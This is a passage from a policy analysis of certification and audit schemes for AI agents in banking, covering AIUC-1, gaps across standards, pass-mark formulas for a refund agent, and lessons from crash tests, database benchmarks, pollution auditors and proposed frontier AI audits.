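The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it includes tests of the agent itself. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

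Auditors accredited by AIUC check the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that certification typically takes four to eight weeks and the certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The certified company also receives a full audit report, which buyers should ask for because the certificate alone doesn't show how the agent performed.

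AIUC's example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund fits the bank well. The company would limit the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log what it does. A tester would then try to make it break those limits. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. AIUC leaves the financial institution to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

These controls would help against a fraudster who tried to talk the agent into a $10,000 refund, but they might not catch an authorised refund of $35 that should have been $25. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in the Princeton tests, and it can happen without breaking any limit on tools or transactions. The company would have to think of adding this error to the list of risks that outside testers must examine.

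AIUC-1 also requires outside testing for false statements every three months. The requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, calls for a report on the method, the findings and the progress of any fixes. The published requirements set no maximum rate of false statements, though AIUC may apply one in its own tests.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent had no failures in 417 independent tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.7%. But the tests simulate attacks and difficult situations, so even a perfect score would not measure how often the agent makes mistakes in ordinary conversations.

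Catastrophic-risk testing is relevant to only two of AIUC-1's 51 requirements, one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and one on cyberattacks. For both, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. A pass can therefore help the bank's assistant meet those two requirements, but the bank or its vendor has to meet the others by different means. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the underlying model can't establish whether a company properly controls the system it has built. This is correct, though AIUC acknowledges that it benefits if regulators agree.

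Insurance is meant to give companies a financial reason to get certified. Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with the certificate, which comes with insurance underwritten in the Lloyd's market.

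The same arrangement creates conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses its auditor, who may want repeat business. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because claims on certified agents would cost them money. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says those claims would reduce AIUC's commission, which is a weaker incentive than if AIUC had to pay the claims itself.

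BSI, which is accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, also audits operational controls for AIUC-1 (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as combined assurance for AI agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

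### Which gaps the standards cover

The table shows how each standard treats the bank's five main concerns as of December 2026. "Process" means the company should have a procedure, and "test" means someone should measure how the AI behaves. A cell is empty if the standard has nothing specific on that concern, even if a careful company would include it in a general risk assessment.

| Standard | Data custody | Data disclosure | Reliability | Continuity | Liability |
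|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Process | Process | Empty | Empty |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Process | Process | Empty | Process | Empty |
| SOC 2, with all optional categories | Process | Process | Process | Process | Empty |
| NIST framework and generative-AI profile (advice only) | Process | Process and test | Process and test | Process | Process |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Empty | Process and test (planned) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
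| EU AI Act standards (high-risk uses) | Empty | Process (in preparation) | Process and test (in preparation) | Empty | Empty |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Empty | Test (partial) | Test (harmful replies, not accuracy) | Empty | Empty |
| AIUC-1 | Process | Process and test | Process and test | Empty | Process |

Sixteen of the 40 cells are empty, and none contains a threshold, meaning a fixed minimum that the bank's assistant would have to reach.

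Liability has the most empty cells. This is partly reasonable, since courts and contracts, not auditors, decide who pays. AIUC-1 requires a plan for handling false statements that cause customers substantial financial loss, including who is responsible for the response. The standard does not determine whether the bank or its provider bears the loss, and the insurance is a separate contract with its own limits.

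The gap on continuity is harder to excuse, because an auditor could easily check whether a company has a fallback and when the company last tested it. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 cover disruption in general, but neither was written for the case where a supplier withdraws one model while its computers keep running. AIUC-1 requires failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and false statements, but not for the loss of the model. AIUC suggested in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that banks keep evidence of continuity and exit arrangements for high-risk uses, so it could add this to its own standard.

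A buyer can fill more of the table by combining documents. A vendor with AIUC-1 certification and a SOC 2 report that includes availability would have at least a process for every column. The bank would still have to write its own accuracy threshold into the contract. For example, it could require the assistant to get at least 95% of refund decisions right on 300 unseen cases, with a new test after every change of model.

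## Would a standard for business fitness work?

If every bank writes its own accuracy test into its contracts, a vendor with 50 bank customers has to take 50 tests, and nobody can compare the results. A shared standard could replace much of this work. Certification would have to cover one job at a time, because an agent that handles refunds well can still give bad mortgage advice.

### A certificate for a refund agent

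Suppose a vendor sells banks an agent that decides customers' refund requests and issues the refunds. The certificate would have to define the use, such as refunding late fees of up to $50 to retail customers, with access to the customer's own records and one payment tool. A bank that also let the agent settle disputed card payments would be going outside the certified use.

Every vendor's agent would take the same test. A decision would count as correct only if the outcome, the amount and the recipient were all correct. People who know bank fees and consumer law should write the test cases. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI evaluations often borrow the authority of formal standards, which rest on consensus among experts in the subject. AI companies design many of these evaluations themselves, and people who know how to build a model don't necessarily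 know consumer law.

The pass mark should rise with the cost of an error and with the agent's freedom to act alone. One way to set it is to limit the expected loss per request. If *T* is the highest acceptable loss, *L* is the average cost of an error and *u* is the share of errors that nobody catches before the money moves, then

highest acceptable error rate = *T* / (*u* × *L*).

The table assumes a limit of 50 cents per request and staff who catch 80% of errors when they approve each decision. Both figures are invented. The last column shows how many cases the agent would have to handle without error to demonstrate at 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

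| Cost of an error | Who approves the payment | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (late fee) | Staff | 10% | 29 |
| $25 (late fee) | Nobody | 2% | 149 |
| $1,000 (disputed payment) | Staff | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| $1,000 (disputed payment) | Nobody | 0.05% | 5,990 |

Everything in the table depends on the 50-cent figure, and customers would bear much of the loss. If each bank chose it alone, the standard would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, which lets companies set their own targets. Banks, consumer groups and regulators would have to agree on it. They would also need a separate limit for rare, severe errors, such as paying a stranger.

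An examiner independent of the vendor and the bank would run the test and confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. The certificate would name the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and would lapse if any of them changed materially. Even an upgrade can make a system worse at its job. In TechFinitive's *Enterprise AI doesn't need better demos*, Jeff Smith of DevRev, which sells business AI, writes that accuracy on the company's own benchmark dropped when it moved to a newer release of the same model family, though he gives no figures. Correcting one line of the fee table should require only a short retest, or banks would have a reason to leave mistakes in place.

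Banks would also report serious errors to the organisation that runs the scheme. If a faulty update made the agent refund the wrong amount to 500 customers at one bank, other banks could switch to manual approval the same day. Over time, the reports would show whether certified agents make fewer mistakes.

### Do certificates predict fewer failures?

Researchers can answer that question for cars because the American government records every fatal crash on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, began a side-impact test in 2003. A 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h, and IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

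Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, studied police-reported left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 involving models with standard side airbags. An estimated 92 of every 100,000 drivers died in vehicles rated good, compared with 347 in vehicles rated poor. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones.

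Teoh and Lund worked for the institute that runs the test, and their study was not an experiment. But the difference is large, and the adjustments changed it only a little. Manufacturers also responded to the ratings. The share of tested vehicles rated good rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010.

Another IIHS test predicts deaths much less well. In the small-overlap test, introduced in 2012, a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were only 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. Results from a refund standard would likewise need to be checked against real errors, since a sensible-looking test may predict them poorly.

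The evidence on management-system certificates is less direct. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. According to the study's open-access abstract, sales, employment and pay also grew faster at surviving adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

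Matching makes the two groups more alike, but it can't rule out that better managers are more likely to seek a certificate. The study also measured how companies and their employees fared, not how many faulty products customers received. The bank can therefore treat the study as some evidence that a certified supplier will survive, but very little that the supplier's refunds will be right.

Security certificates raise a similar problem. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that checks five basic technical controls. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Companies that apply for a certificate may already be more careful, so the scheme probably didn't cause the whole difference. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a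 large supply chain that had around 80% fewer security incidents after certification became compulsory. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the requirement.

### Database benchmarks and gaming

Database buyers in the 1980s were in much the same position as buyers of AI agents are now. Vendors published impressive speeds from tests they ran themselves, often after dropping the difficult parts. In 1988 eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on common tests (Shanley, 1998, *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*).

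The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, simulated simple bank transactions. A system had to complete 90% of them in under two seconds, and the vendor had to publish its test data and the system's full cost. The first result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions a second at $25,500 for each transaction per second. The best result ever was 3,692 transactions a second at $4,873, or 111 times the speed at about a fifth of the unit price.

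Shanley, who wrote this history for the TPC, accepts that databases in ordinary use did not become 111 times faster. Vendors had improved their products and fixed faults that the test exposed, but they had also learned how to run the test well. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not mention such options.

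The council never ruled on the accusation, but it banned features designed mainly to improve scores without helping real customers. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994. The council also began requiring a certified auditor to approve each result before publication. It still had to police advertising, and its news archive lists a 2009 reprimand of Oracle for breaking its rules on the fair use of results.

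Carmakers also concentrated on what the test measured. IIHS at first ran its small-overlap test only on the driver's side. It then tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good for drivers. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one performed at a good level on the passenger's side, and one would have rated poor. Drivers were better protected, so designing to a test can bring real improvements, but they may be limited to what the test measures.

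A refund standard could forbid vendors to train on the test cases, keep most cases secret and replace some of them each round. The ban would be harder to enforce than the TPC's, because an auditor may be able to find a database option that is useful only in a benchmark, but a model trained on thousands of requests resembling the test contains no such separate option. The examiner could reword the requests and change the fees to see whether the score falls. That would expose an agent that had memorised answers, but not one that was weak on a kind of request nobody had thought to include.

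### Common thresholds for different systems

Refund rules differ from one company to another, even within banking, which makes a common test hard to write. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) faced a similar difficulty because its members sold very different machines. It specified what a system had to do and let each vendor decide how. A common test could likewise specify what an AI refund agent has to do, whatever model it uses, and each bank could add cases about its own products.

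A common pass mark would still leave room for local failures. Suppose an agent makes errors in 1% of ordinary late-fee requests. At one bank, 5% of requests involve an unusual rule for joint accounts, and the agent gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate there is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%,

which is above the 2% limit for an agent acting alone. The certificate would be accurate about the common cases and misleading about this bank. The local test is therefore essential, and each bank would have to keep doing some of the work that the standard was meant to save.

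The scheme could have narrower standards for different kinds of bank, but each would cover fewer products and cost more per product. The TPC split one of its benchmarks in two. TPC-D measured how fast databases answered complex business questions, but IBM then introduced a technique that calculates the answers to expected questions in advance. This made TPC-D meaningless as a single measure, according to ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999). The TPC replaced it with TPC-R, which allowed the technique, and TPC-H, which tested questions that nobody had planned for.

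### Standards that age

IBM's technique had been on the market for less than a year when ESJ described its effect on TPC-D. AI changes even faster, so a committee could spend two years writing a test that the next model makes useless.

A fitness standard should go out of date more slowly than a test of what models can do, because its threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Paying a customer $25 too little will be just as wrong in 2030. If every agent eventually passes, the test will no longer help buyers rank them, but they will all be good enough for the job. This happened with IIHS's original frontal crash test, launched in 1995. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* explains that most vehicles were rated marginal or poor at first, and all now earn good ratings. IIHS has since introduced a harder version that also measures injuries to a passenger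 in the back.

Researchers can find what a test misses by studying failures among products that passed it. Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez (2015), in *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts of vehicles*, examined real crashes that seriously injured people in vehicles with good side-impact ratings. A refund scheme could study its incident reports in the same way.

But IIHS could take years over this, because carmakers redesign their models slowly. Anthropic's last two Fable updates came about 11 weeks apart on average. If a full retest took six weeks, the newest version would be certified for only about five weeks before the next one replaced it. A bank could stay on the older, certified version, but it would have to wait for improvements, including security fixes. Automated tests could shorten the delay, except where people have to judge the answers.

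### Examiners paid by their clients

An examiner who depends on a vendor for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues.

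The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly chose half for a reformed audit system. Each plant in that half had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee, set in advance, from a central pool. An independent agency then revisited some plants to check the readings. Auditors in the reformed system reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, its main result doesn't show which mattered most.

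A refund scheme could copy this design. Vendors would pay the scheme, which would assign examiners at random and rerun a sample of the tests. But the law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit. A vendor that disliked its examiner could leave a voluntary scheme for a more lenient one, so random assignment would work only if buyers, insurers or the law required that scheme's certificate.

### Frontier AI audits

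*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for outside auditors, and it concerns the companies that develop the models. It proposes giving independent experts access to confidential information so they can check the companies' claims about safety and security. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on its conclusions. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

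| Level | Typical length | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | A short test found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and got the same results | Sophisticated fraud, or faults in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
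| AAL-3 | Several years | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

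These audits would cover more than catastrophic-risk tests do, including theft of users' data and harm from unreliable behaviour. But they would not certify the bank's refund agent, because the auditor would examine the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a finding about one part of a system as a finding about the whole, and the agent includes tools and instructions that the bank supplies.

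The proposal's rules on expiry and independence would suit a refund standard well. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption stopped being true. They would also disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

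Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body to supervise them. The body would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is close to a system of licensed independent verifiers, in which the government approves private examiners who certify companies. The risk of losing a licence discourages examiners from passing bad systems, but only if the supervisor repeats enough of their tests to notice.

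### What Illinois will audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California's similar law has no such requirement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

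The Illinois audits will not cover whether a model is fit for business use. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, which concerns catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk much as California does. The section also requires developers to publish each model's intended uses, so an auditor could object if a developer left them out, but would not have to check whether the model performed well in those uses.

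The bank would get some useful information. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, including an assessment of its internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The Act deals with only part of the Gujarat problem. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. The audit provisions don't require that auditors be assigned at random or that anyone repeat a sample of their work.

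Incident reporting has the same narrow scope. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the term covers only events such as a loss of control that injures somebody or harm from a catastrophic risk. It would not cover an agent underpaying 10,000 refunds.

### Rewards for companies that conform

A voluntary standard needs to offer companies something in return. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate when the minister praised the scheme. That is about 0.6%, ten years after the scheme began.

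A law could protect certified companies from some lawsuits. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI, and that certified developers gain a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also more reason to prefer a lenient certifier. Customers would bear losses caused by the certifier's mistakes.

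A weaker benefit would be safer. A court could presume that the bank took reasonable care if it used a certified agent for the certified job, but the customer could rebut this with evidence that the bank knew about errors and ignored them. The bank would then still have a reason to fix faults that the test missed.

In Illinois, a developer can comply with the state's Act by meeting federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. This avoids duplicate audits, but it would not give the bank a defence if a customer sued over a refund.

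Insurers could offer certified companies lower premiums if certified systems cause fewer claims. Large buyers can also demand a certificate. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. In the British supply-chain case, one organisation's demand was enough to get its many partners certified, whatever they thought of the certificate.

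### Whether small firms could afford it

Compulsory certificates would be hardest on small firms. Even the cheapest frontier audit would cost more than many small businesses spend on all their software. Companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, running TPC benchmarks.

A refund test could be much cheaper, because the number of cases it needs depends on the stakes. If an expert costs $40 an hour and takes five minutes to decide the right answer to each case (both figures are invented), the 149 cases needed to test an agent that handles late fees on its own would cost about $500. The 5,990 cases needed for disputed payments would cost about $20,000. A shop might reasonably need no certificate if it uses AI only to draft replies that its owner reads before sending.

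The vendor could also pay for the main test and spread the cost across its customers. If certification cost $200,000 a year, including retests after updates, a vendor with 500 customers would need to charge each one $400, while a start-up with five would need to charge $40,000. A standard meant to protect small buyers could therefore leave them with only large vendors to choose from. A public body could subsidise a new vendor's first test, but the vendor would still have to pay for a retest after each major update.
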